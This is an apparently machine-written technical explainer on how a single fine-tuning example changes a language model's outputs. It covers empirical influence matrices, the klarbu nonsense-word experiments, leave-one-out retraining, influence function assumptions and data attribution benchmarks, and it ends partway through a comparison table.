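# How a Single Fine-Tuning Example Changes a Language Model's Outputs, and What Properties That Influence Should Have

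## What it means for one training example to influence a model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, and they or their customers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Each training example changes the model slightly, which also changes the probabilities it assigns to texts outside the training set. The influence of an example on another text is the size and direction of the change in that text's probability. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured influence directly by fine-tuning a model on one example and checking which other sentences became more or less likely. They also proposed properties that influence should have in a good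 learner, and found that the models they tested fell short of most of them.

### From next-token prediction to per-token loss

A language model calculates which tokens (words or fragments of words) are most likely to follow a prompt and builds its output from them. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses the term "pre-training" for the process in which the model learns to do this.

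Matelsky and colleagues made up the sentence "a klarbu is a pimjon". A model might split it into seven tokens: a, klar, bu, is, a, pim, jon. It gives a probability to the first token, then to each later token given the ones before it. For illustration, suppose these probabilities are 0.05, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.2, 0.3, 0.0001 and 0.01. A model that wasn't trained on either noun should give higher probabilities to "is a" than to the tokens in the nouns. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of all seven, about three in a quadrillion.

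Numbers that small are awkward, so researchers take the logarithm of each probability, which turns the product into a sum. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and flipping the sign gives a quantity that is large when the text is unexpected. Here the sum comes to 33.4. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 4.78, the per-token loss:

loss = −(1/N) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_N | t₁ … t_N₋₁)]

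The division keeps a long sentence from scoring worse just for its length. It also makes the loss an average over very unequal parts. In this example, the four fragments of the invented nouns account for 27.6 of the 33.4, so a model could lower its loss on the sentence substantially just by learning the spelling of "klarbu".

Per-token loss is also called cross-entropy loss. Its exponential is the perplexity, which is about 119 for the klarbu sentence, as if the model were choosing among 119 equally likely tokens at each point. Averaged over large bodies of text, the same measure tracks the progress of whole models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should use it to compare their systems and to inform shared safety standards.

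### One gradient step and what it disturbs

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Phi-3, the language model in the 2024 experiments, has 3.82 billion of them. To train it on the klarbu sentence, a program first computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves all the weights a short distance the other way:

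new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Matelsky and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for their language-model experiments. Pre-training repeats the step a huge number of times, usually on small batches of examples. Fine-tuning takes the same kind of step but starts from weights that already predict text well.

If the step is short enough, the klarbu sentence becomes more likely, because the gradient gives the direction that raises its probability. The effect on other sentences is harder to predict, because the network doesn't store facts about klarbus separately. The weights that changed also help compute the probabilities of other sentences, some of which rise while others fall.

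Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, has a handy pair of terms for this: the "updating example" supplies the gradient, and the "observing example" is the one whose probability the researcher watches. Suppose the updating example is "a klarbu is a pimjon" and the observing example is "a klarbu has a greev". If the per-token loss on the second falls from 5.0 to 4.9, the first has an empirical influence of +0.1 on it. A positive number means that the observed text became more likely. (The general formula in the 2024 paper subtracts in the other order, which reverses the sign.)

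Matelsky and colleagues used nonsense words because a rise in the probability of a related sentence would otherwise be hard to attribute to one fine-tuning example. A model such as Phi-3 has been trained on so much text that a true sentence about elephants will rarely add new information. They built pronounceable words from random syllables ("klarbu" but never "klrb"), and repeated the experiments with new words in case one happened to resemble something real.

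### Added, removed or reweighted

Researchers use the word "influence" for the answers to different questions, and the answers need not agree.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been absent. The straightforward way to find out is to delete the point, train again and compare the two models' predictions. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example in a dataset of a billion would take a billion further training runs, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes leave-one-out retraining as typically infeasible.

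The classical definition of an example's influence is its leave-one-out effect, the change in the model when that example is removed from the training data. This definition assumes that training is deterministic, so that the same data always produces the same weights (*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, 2025). Real training runs shuffle their data and start from random weights, so two runs on identical data end with somewhat different weights. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives this variation between runs as one reason researchers increasingly doubt that the leave-one-out effect is the right target. Another is that it can miss what examples do as a group. If ten sentences in the training data state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, although the model would not learn the fact if all ten were deleted.

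To estimate a training example's effect without retraining the model, Koh and Liang used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. In ordinary training on n examples, each example's loss has weight 1/n in the average. An influence function uses calculus to estimate, from the finished model alone, how fast the best parameters would change if one example's weight increased slightly. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1/n, so Koh and Liang multiplied this rate by −1/n to approximate the leave-one-out effect.

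In a first-order approximation, which treats the model's response to a change in an example's weight as linear, adding an example and removing it have equal and opposite effects. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) noted this equivalence in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, where they asked what would happen if a given sequence were added to the training set. *CUPID* (2025), which deals with choosing training data for robots, likewise defines "add-one-in" and "leave-one-out" influences that differ only in sign. The actual effects can differ in size, however. Adding a second copy of a sentence that the model has memorized changes almost nothing, while removing the only copy may leave the model unable to reproduce it.

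Fine-tuning on one example tests a particular form of the addition question. Strictly, adding an example would mean training a new model on the enlarged dataset, where the klarbu sentence would be one among billions and later examples could dilute its effect. Fine-tuning puts the sentence last and gives it its own training step. Matelsky and colleagues do not distinguish the two in their notation. They start from a model trained on everything except some body of knowledge, fine-tune it on the missing part, and treat the result as the complete model. This idealisation is reasonable for studying what a model learns from new material, but much less useful for finding which documents in the original training data made a model behave as it does. The removal question does not apply to the klarbu sentence, since it was never in the original data.

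*The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021) shows that fine-tuning matches the reweighting estimate when it consists of a single gradient step and the loss curves equally in every direction around the current weights. The second condition simplifies the math, but real networks do not meet it.

The term "empirical influence function" adds to the confusion because it has one sense in regression and another in research on language models. *Simfluence* (2023), a paper on simulating training runs, cites a 1980 article by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg that has the phrase in its title and is about detecting influential cases in regression.

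### Generalisation at its smallest scale

A model generalises when training on some examples improves its performance on others it has not seen. Training is a long series of small steps, and each step also affects how the model handles text other than the example used in that step. These effects build up into the model's final behaviour on unseen text. The effect of one example on one sentence the model was not trained on is the smallest measurable piece of generalisation.

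Several research groups had reached this view before anyone applied it to invented facts. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) studied mostly image classifiers and asked whether a small gradient step on one input also lowers the loss on another. If it does, they call the network stiff between the two. When the first input comes from the training set and the second from held-out data, stiffness directly measures how well improvement on training examples carries over to new ones. They found that early in training, a step on one image helped other images of the same class, and later it began to help other classes too. Once the network started to overfit, improving on its training data while getting worse on new data, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class, so a step on one image no longer consistently helped similar images.

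Training on one text must have some influence on others, or the learner would only memorise, but influence on the wrong texts does damage. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) calls a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and very little for dissimilar ones. For example, a training step on a picture of an Egyptian cat should change the prediction for a Persian cat, while a step on a German shepherd should barely change the prediction for a trailer truck. Such a network can learn a new example without spoiling most of what it already gets right. According to *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021), which proposes its own simplified model of deep learning, later work showed that local elasticity implies good generalisation.

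The pattern of influence also gives clues to how a model generalises. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language summary of work by Grosse and colleagues, argues that if a model answered by splicing together pieces of its training data, the most influential texts for an answer should contain nearly the same thoughts. It treats influential texts that share only an abstract theme with the answer as a sign that the model has formed higher-level concepts.

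### The proposed properties

Matelsky and colleagues began from the generalisation they would want of a good learner in the real world, and turned it into demands on influence:

- Influence should generally shrink as the distance in meaning between two texts grows.
- Influence should be sparse and selective, with most examples uninformative about most others.
- Clean examples should strongly influence noisy ones, while noisy examples should have little effect on clean ones.
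- If A causes B and B causes C, training on those two facts should make it more likely, by the model's lights, that A causes C.
- Influence should follow set membership and part-whole relations, so that "all mammals have hearts" supports hearts in elephants without turning everything with a heart into an elephant, and a part of a part counts as a part of the whole.
- Influence should respect logical implication, including negation and statements of uncertainty.

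Matelsky and colleagues call their list of demands "somewhat superficial" and suggest that later work should draw on what linguists know about the logical relations in human language. The list was not derived from a theory of learning. Some of the demands are also harder to meet than others. A system that looked up the most similar stored sentence could satisfy the first, which requires only a sensible measure of similarity. Similarity is not enough for cause, membership and implication, because these relations have a direction. "A klarbu is a pimjon" and "a pimjon is a klarbu" use the same words and are very similar, yet learning the first gives only weak grounds for believing the second.

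Negation is harder to judge than the list suggests, because per-token loss measures how expected a text is, not whether the model treats it as true. After a training step on "a klarbu is a pimjon", the sentence "a klarbu is not a pimjon" may well become more likely too, because it contains the same two strange nouns, which the step has made more likely. A rise in the denial's likelihood therefore doesn't prove that the model's logic is bad. It is more informative to check whether the claim's likelihood rose more than the denial's.

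## Measuring influence by fine-tuning on one example

To measure the empirical influence of one text on another, a researcher computes the model's loss on the second text, fine-tunes the model on the first, and computes the loss again. Matelsky and colleagues did this for every pair in several small sets of texts. They point out that because the method needs only the model's output probabilities, it works even on a model whose weights are secret, as long as its owner allows fine-tuning.

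### The procedure

For a set of n texts, the steps are:

1. Compute the original model's per-token loss on every text. These n numbers are the baseline.
2. Load a fresh copy of the model and fine-tune it on the first text alone.
3. Compute the loss of the fine-tuned copy on all n texts.
4. Subtract each new loss from its baseline. The n differences form the first row of the influence matrix.
5. Restore the original weights and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next text, until every row is full.

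If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θᵢ for the weights after fine-tuning on text i, the entry in row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = L(xⱼ; θ₀) − L(xⱼ; θᵢ)

where L is the per-token loss. Without step 5, the second row would describe a model that had already learned the first text. Some optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes) also keep running averages of past gradients, and those need resetting too.

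Equation 4 in the 2024 paper, the general formula mentioned earlier, has the opposite sign, but the paper isn't consistent. For the language-model experiment, Matelsky and colleagues describe influence as the difference between the baseline loss and the fine-tuned loss, in that order, which suggests the sign used here.

### Reading an influence matrix

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baseline losses are 4.78 for "a klarbu is a pimjon", 5.10 for "all pimjons have a greev" and 3.20 for "Frogs and toads often hibernate in winter". After fine-tuning on the klarbu sentence, the losses are 4.38, 4.95 and 3.21. Subtracting gives the first row of this matrix, and two more runs give the other two rows.

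| Fine-tuned on | Effect on klarbu sentence | Effect on pimjon sentence | Effect on frog sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a klarbu is a pimjon | +0.40 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| all pimjons have a greev | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.01 |
| Frogs and toads often hibernate in winter | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

Each row gives the effects of training on one example. Training on the klarbu sentence made that sentence much more likely, made the pimjon sentence somewhat more likely, and barely changed the likelihood of the frog sentence. Each column gives the effects on one text, so the middle column shows how each of the three runs changed the likelihood of "all pimjons have a greev".

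The diagonal holds the effect of each example on itself. These entries should be positive. If one is close to zero, the step was too small for the model to learn the example, and the rest of that row means little. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes rows easier to compare when some examples caused larger changes than others. Here, training on the klarbu sentence produced 38% as much improvement on the pimjon sentence as on the klarbu sentence itself (0.15 out of 0.40). Training on the pimjon sentence produced 24% as much improvement on the klarbu sentence as on itself (0.12 out of 0.50).

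Larger matrices are easier to read as heat maps, and Matelsky and colleagues looked for bands in theirs. A horizontal band means that one training example changed the likelihood of all the texts by a similar amount. A vertical band means that one text became more likely whichever example the model was fine-tuned on. This can happen when fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to produce short sentences of a certain form.

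### Digits with clothing labels

Matelsky and colleagues started with images, where it is easier to guess which examples should influence which others. They trained a small convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) on FashionMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They then fine-tuned it on single images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in the same format.

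The network can output only clothing labels, so the experiment assigns one to each digit. For example, classifying a 7 as a shoe counts as correct. The pairing is arbitrary, which is useful because learning about shoes gives the network no good reason to classify a 7 as one. The loss on a digit is the negative log-probability of its assigned label.

The paper tests the effect of data quality by adding random noise, at two strengths, to every pixel in copies of the digits. It gives two conflicting criteria for a good learner. The first is that a noisy digit should teach the network less about other digits than a clean one does. The second is that the difference between these two effects should be zero, which the paper describes as noise having no influence. A network that met the second criterion would learn as much about other digits from a noisy digit as from a clean one, and so would fail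 the first. Only the first matches the paper's listed property that noisy examples should have little effect on clean ones.

### Sentences about klarbus

Matelsky and colleagues chose Phi-3 for the language experiment, partly because it is small enough to fine-tune directly. Many researchers fine-tune large models by training a small set of added weights instead, and the team wanted to avoid any differences this might introduce. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Phi-3 on each entry in a set for one epoch (one pass through the training material), with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of one millionth, then evaluated each copy on all the entries. They repeated the experiment with ten random draws of made-up words and averaged the results.

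They call each set of entries a knowledge domain. The appendix lists four that consist of templates, with slots for the made-up words:

| Domain | Entries | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | 10 | "{A} belongs to the set of {B}", with reversed, negated and "might belong" versions |
| Chain induces | 5 | "Whenever {A} happens, it causes {B} to happen", alone and in chains of two and four links |
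| Transitivity | 12 | "a klarbu is a pimjon", "all pimjons have a greev", the conclusion "a klarbu has a greev", and denials |
| Squares | 6 | Statements that squares belong to a made-up set and that this set belongs to the rectangles, with variations |

The squares domain mixes real and made-up words. Phi-3 had presumably already learned that squares are rectangles, so this domain tests whether a nonsense word can link two familiar ones. Two more domains contain claims from the abstracts of scientific preprints.

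Some entries are groups of sentences. For instance, one row of the transitivity matrix comes from a model fine-tuned on both "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev", because neither fact alone implies that a klarbu has a greev. The "belongs to" domain includes a similar pair of facts twice, once as separate sentences and once joined by "and", so it can show whether the model combines facts more easily when they are in one sentence.

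Other entries serve as controls. The frog sentence, from the "belongs to" domain, is unrelated to the entries around it. "A skimoy is a krombom" has the same form as the klarbu sentence but different nouns, so any rise in its probability after training on the klarbu sentence must come from the form. The transitivity domain includes the words "klarbu", "greev" and "pimjon" on their own, which show how much of an effect comes from the words alone.

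The templates do not cover all the desired properties. None of them is about parts and wholes, and none has the form "A is bigger than B", which Matelsky and colleagues use to describe their transitivity test.

They built a second matrix for each domain without fine-tuning, by putting each entry in the prompt and measuring how the losses on the other entries changed. This gives a comparison between learning a fact through the weights and reading it in context.

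### What the design choices can distort

Matelsky and colleagues tried a range of learning rates. Rates that were too low left every loss unchanged, and rates that were too high made the influence values noisy. They chose one millionth, from what they call a "stable plateau" in between. The unchanged losses probably come from rounding. In exact arithmetic even a tiny step would change the loss slightly, but computers store each weight to a limited number of digits, so a small enough update is lost.

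For small steps, the change in loss is proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate should double every entry in the influence matrix. The plateau should therefore be a range of learning rates over which the relative sizes of the entries, rather than the entries themselves, stay constant. If the relative sizes change with the learning rate, a conclusion drawn at one rate may not hold at another.

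The effect of a learning rate of one millionth depends on the optimiser, and Matelsky and colleagues do not name the one they used for Phi-3. In their equations, they assume plain stochastic gradient descent, the update rule from the previous section. Many language-model researchers use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step after Adam is initialised, the result is roughly the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by about one millionth. Over 3.82 billion weights, that adds up to a total distance of about 0.06. Plain gradient descent would need a gradient of length 62,000 to move the model as far, and gradients in fine-tuning are usually far shorter.

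The choice of optimiser also affects how examples compare. With plain gradient descent, a surprising sentence tends to have a larger gradient and so causes a larger step, whereas Adam's first step is about the same length for every sentence. Trying to reproduce the 2024 matrices with the wrong optimiser could therefore give quite different results, even at the same learning rate.

The number of steps also affects the result. A single step measures how the model responds at its current weights. With several steps, the program recomputes the gradient after each update, and the model may start to memorise the example word for word. Several steps are closer to how people fine-tune models, but they make the result depend more on the training schedule. Matelsky and colleagues mention "one or a handful" of steps per example. With a batch size of 1, a chain of four sentences would take four steps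 and a single sentence would take one, so the rows of a matrix aren't strictly comparable.

When influence is measured by whole-sentence loss, it can be larger for learning to spell a made-up word than for learning the fact about it, because the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) breaks made-up words into fragments. In the illustration from the previous section, the fragments "bu" after "klar" and "jon" after "pim" each had a probability of 0.01. If a training step doubles both and changes nothing else, the influence on the sentence is +0.20, even though the model has learned some spelling and nothing about what a klarbu is. If the step instead doubles only the probability of "pim" after "a klarbu is a", where the sentence makes its claim, the influence is +0.10.

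Length normalisation can also mislead. "A klarbu is not a pimjon" has eight tokens instead of seven, so the same improvement in spelling gives it +0.17 per token. The claim then seems to have gained more than its denial, although the model has learned nothing that favours either. Using the total instead of dividing by the number of tokens removes this gap, but longer texts then tend to show larger changes because they have more tokens.

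In their study of influence functions, Sindlinger and colleagues scored sentences by their total log-probability and found that other scoring methods did not substantively change their conclusions. This is only partly reassuring, because their sentences came in closely matched pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", so length could have had little effect. They also subtracted the influence on the wrong sentence from the influence on the right one. The same subtraction would help with klarbus, because "A klarbu is a pimjon" and "a pimjon is a klarbu" contain the same words, so most of the spelling effect should cancel out. Another remedy is to measure only the probability of "pimjon" after "a klarbu is a".

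Each made-up word has two to five syllables. Matelsky and colleagues deliberately ignored the tokenizer when combining syllables, because choosing common tokens might have produced words that Phi-3 had already seen. The number of tokens can therefore vary from word to word. Averaging over ten draws reduces the effect of these differences, but it also hides how much the results vary between draws. Results also vary separately between seeds, and this variation affects longer training runs more.

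### The tail-patch test

Researchers who trace a model's answers back to its training data use a similar one-step measurement. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which ranks training passages for a given answer by comparing their gradients with the answer's gradient. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without each top-ranked passage was impractical, so the paper uses the one-step measurement to test whether those passages affected the model.

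A tail-patch step measures how much one more training step on a single retrieved passage changes the probability of the correct answer. The extra step starts from the finished model and keeps its pre-training settings. The final score averages the change over the top ten passages for each fact, and then over 5,415 facts.

The test measures loss only on the answer. For the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", it scores the target "USA", excluding the prompt's own words, which avoids the problem with whole-sentence loss. Chang and colleagues measured the change in probability instead, but loss is more sensitive for unlikely targets such as made-up words. If a word's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the change in probability is only 0.0001, while the loss falls by 0.69.

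Among 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the passages TrackStar selected had an average tail-patch score of +0.90%, compared with +0.41% for those selected by BM25, a standard keyword-search method. Sentences that stated the fact scored +0.52%, so training on them helped less than training on TrackStar's selections. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that support a fact are often different from those that most influence the model's answer.

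TrackStar has an advantage in this test because it compares gradients, which is a way of predicting what a training step will do. But a simpler gradient comparison scored only +0.04% when Chang and colleagues searched C4, the collection of web pages the model was trained on. Its top results were often long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Rescaling all the gradients to the same magnitude raised the score to +1.95%, and the full TrackStar method reached +2.11%.

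The tail-patch test on C4 also differs from the klarbu experiment because the model had already trained on C4 twice, so the extra step was at least the third time it trained on each passage. A low score could mean that the passage never mattered or that the model had already learned what it could from it.

Chang and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate than the Phi-3 experiment. They used the Adafactor optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 that decays during training. After 187,000 steps it would have fallen to about 0.0023, which is still over two thousand times the Phi-3 rate. Adafactor rescales gradients in its own way, so the model's weights didn't necessarily move two thousand times as far.

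Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, changed the test by taking one step on several top-ranked examples together and recording the size of the relative change in likelihood without its sign. They argue that ignoring the sign suits open-ended text, where an influential example can make a passage either more or less likely. It wouldn't suit the klarbu experiment, where the direction of the change matters most.

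Random examples give a background level for the test, and that level can vary widely between models. In a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a step on one random example changed the likelihood of a generated text by 1.6% on average. In a model trained on a small set of books, the average change was 42.9%. Small changes in per-token loss can produce changes this large because the likelihood of a long text is a product of many probabilities. For a text of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.0036 in per-token loss raises the likelihood by 43%.

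The test's main advantage is that the compute it needs stays manageable as models grow. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare attribution methods on a model with 70 billion parameters. The paper's own method scored up to 2.2 times as high as an earlier one.

### What it costs

A full influence matrix for n texts takes n fine-tuning runs and n² + n loss evaluations, including n for the baseline. The transitivity domain has 12 entries, so it needs 12 runs and 156 evaluations, or 120 runs and 1,560 evaluations for ten draws of words. This takes little compute, since Matelsky and colleagues could fine-tune on one example in under a second.

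The evaluations become the bottleneck as the set grows. Fine-tuning separately on each of a million texts would take about 12 days at one run per second. The matrix would also need a trillion evaluations, which would take more than 30 years at a thousand per second. Matelsky and colleagues accept that their method can't handle millions of examples and suggest gradient-based estimates for that scale.

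A researcher who cares about only one target text needs just one column of the matrix. That removes most of the evaluations but still requires a fine-tuning run for every training example. Chang and colleagues avoided this by first ranking the 365 million passages in C4, then testing only the top ten for each fact, which took about 54,000 training steps in all. The test can't find influential passages that the ranking missed.

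Berdoz and colleagues reversed the procedure. They fine-tuned on the target text and checked how the loss changed on every training example, so the number of fine-tuning runs depended on the number of targets rather than the size of the training data. For each target, they trained one copy of the model for ten steps to make the text more likely and another for ten steps to make it less likely, then ranked the training examples by the difference in loss between the two copies. The method still needs two full passes over the training data, which they consider impractical for the largest models. It also uses a row of the matrix in place of a column, so it works only if the influence of A on B predicts the influence of B on A well.

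## Whether the measurement agrees with removing the example and retraining

Fine-tuning a finished model on one example takes far less computation than training a new model without it, but the two methods can produce different results. In 2026 tests on GPT-2, a small language model, estimates of influence agreed better with retraining when the training run lasted 16 updates than when it lasted several hundred, although the tests also differed in other ways.

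### Adding an example late, removing it from the start

The leave-one-out effect of an example on a text is

leave-one-out effect = loss after training without the example − loss after training with it

A positive value means that the example had made the text more likely, so the sign matches that of empirical influence.

If the klarbu sentence came early in a full training run, thousands of later steps would start from weights it had already changed. Suppose it shifts one weight slightly. If the loss on the later data curves upwards around that weight, as in a valley, each later step shrinks the shift a little. When the learning rate times the curvature is 0.001, each step leaves 99.9% of the shift, so 37% remains after 1,000 steps. If the loss curves downwards by the same amount, as on a ridge, the shift grows by 0.1% per step and reaches 272% of its original size after 1,000 steps. Real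 networks have both kinds of curvature, so parts of an example's effect fade while others grow.

The result of retraining can also depend on where it starts. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between a cold start, which retrains from the original initial weights, and a warm start, which retrains from the finished model. A large network has many solutions that fit its training data about equally well, and the two kinds of retraining can end at different ones. Leave-one-out retraining usually means a cold start, whereas fine-tuning on one example is a warm start followed by very little training.

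### How seeds can hide the effect of one example

Suppose that removing a certain sentence raises the loss on a text by 0.002 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. Three comparisons, each using two unrelated seeds, might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Comparison | Loss with the sentence | Loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
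| 1 | 3.412 | 3.395 | −0.017 |
| 2 | 3.388 | 3.421 | +0.033 |
| 3 | 3.405 | 3.396 | −0.009 |

The average difference, +0.002, happens to equal the true effect, but two of the three comparisons have the wrong sign. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.028 here, fourteen times the effect. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.001, half the effect, would take 800 comparisons, or 1,600 training runs.

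Pairing the seeds helps because much of the random variation cancels when the researcher trains with and without the sentence from the same initial weights, with the same data order and batches. If pairing cuts the standard deviation of the difference to 0.005, 25 pairs are enough. But pairing only helps while the two runs stay close to each other, and small differences between them can grow during training.

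### The influence function formula

For a training example and a test text, the influence function estimate is

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

where n is the number of training examples, g_train and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the example and on the text, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights move. In plain words, it records how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change to the weights in each direction.

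Multiplying one example's gradient by the inverse Hessian gives the distance the weights would move before the other examples' gradients balanced it. A small movement restores the balance where the loss curves steeply, but the same gradient moves the weights much farther where the loss is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with curvature 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The training gradient is (1, 1) and the test gradient is (1, −0.5). A short gradient step on the training example lowers the test loss in proportion to the dot product of the gradients, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the test text becomes more likely. The influence function includes the inverse Hessian, which changes the product to 1/10 − 0.5/0.1 = −4.9. It predicts that the example made the text less likely, because dividing by the curvature gives much more weight to the flat direction. Both calculations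 are correct, but the dot product estimates the effect of one more step, while the influence function estimates the effect on where the weights settle after full training.

For a model the size of Phi-3, the Hessian would have about 15 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. They also usually add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction to keep nearly flat directions from dominating the result. With damping of 100, the result in the two-weight example changes from −4.9 to +0.004, which has the same sign as the gradient step. Heavy damping makes an influence function behave like a rescaled gradient comparison, so the amount of damping partly determines what is being measured.

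### What the formula assumes

The classical derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single best solution, that training has reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Large networks violate all three assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that training typically stops at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary, where the Hessian may have no inverse or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

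Bae and colleagues tested what the formula estimates in such networks. They trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits, removed 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with several other measures of each removal's effect. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the examples in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 against cold-start retraining and from −0.51 to 0.58 against warm-start retraining.

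The estimates agreed much better with a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.99. To compute it, they start from the finished model and raise its loss on one example, while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. Lowering the loss instead would resemble fine-tuning on one example, except that ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise changes to other predictions. Grosse and colleagues interpret influence estimates for language models as approximations of this quantity. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses it as the reference for evaluating estimates for groups of examples, so a good score there does not show that an estimate would predict the effect of retraining without those examples.

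In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five problematic assumptions behind influence functions and found ways around four of them, including convexity. The remaining assumption is that a small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the final model. They proved an upper bound on the distance between two training runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, and found that the distance grew exponentially in practice.

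To see how this affects predictions, Schioppa and colleagues continued training BERT, an older language model, on a sentiment task, each time giving one of 32 training examples slightly less weight. They kept the batches and all other random choices the same, so differences between seeds could not explain the results. After a few steps, the influence scores predicted changes in loss on 16 test examples well, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. They concluded that influence functions can predict an example's effect for only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. The scores were still useful within that limit, since relabelling influential examples and fine-tuning on them for up to 50 steps corrected BERT's mistakes more reliably than using random examples.

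*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that follow an example's effect through the training run. It identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the two factors that govern the error of the approximation itself.

### Influence as a shift in a distribution

Bae and colleagues retrained once for each removed example, so some of the disagreement they found could have come from noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* starts from this possibility and treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models determined by the dataset. It describes leave-one-out as noisy but not broken, and defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example.

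Mean influence is the change in the average output when an example is removed, estimated by averaging over many seeds. Removing an example can also change how much the output varies between training runs. Wasserstein influence captures any change in the distribution of outputs by measuring how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing another point made the predictions far more variable but barely shifted the average, so that point would seem unimportant if only averages were compared.

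The paper also derives the influence function formula without assuming a single best solution. This derivation assumes that training settles into a local minimum as its steps shrink, along with some technical conditions. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the formula's predictions had a correlation of about 90% with an exact calculation of how slightly changing an example's weight would alter the training run. This supports the formula for small models trained for long enough, but a language model whose training stops early does not meet the local-minimum condition.

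On this view, the exponential divergence is less of a problem for influence functions. Two runs that differ by one example may end far apart even though both are typical samples from nearly the same distribution. An influence function might then predict the average effect of the example well but the difference between any single pair of runs badly. Schioppa and colleagues compared individual pairs, so their BERT result doesn't rule this out.

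### Retraining tests on language models

*LoRIF*, the 2026 paper on attribution for very large models, includes a test that averages over seeds. Li and colleagues took 1,024 training sequences from Wikipedia articles and chose 50 at random before computing any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on all the sequences and once with each of the 50 removed in turn, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same initial weights, data order and batches, except that the batch missing the removed sequence had seven sequences instead of eight.

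For each of 487 test texts, they averaged the changes in loss over the seeds and compared these averages with the influence scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.397 for their method, with a 95% interval of 0.385 to 0.408. For LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses gradients less efficiently, the average was 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377). Both methods therefore partly predict the effect of retraining, but they often put examples in the wrong order. The intervals account only for the choice of test texts, so a different set of 50 sequences could have moved both averages outside these intervals.

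Remaining noise in the retraining results also lowers these correlations, so even a perfect method would score below 1. If half the variation in the measured effects were noise, a true correlation of 0.57 would be measured as about 0.40. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) develops a correction for this and tests it on image classifiers with up to 40 retraining seeds.

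Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, removed the noise by fixing the seed. They trained GPT-2 on 512 sequences for 16 updates, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They kept everything else the same, using deterministic arithmetic, and recorded the change in loss on 64 other sequences. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and those changes.

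| Method | Information used | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | Whole training run | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | Whole training run | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | Whole training run | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | Finished model | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
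| TrackStar | Finished model | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

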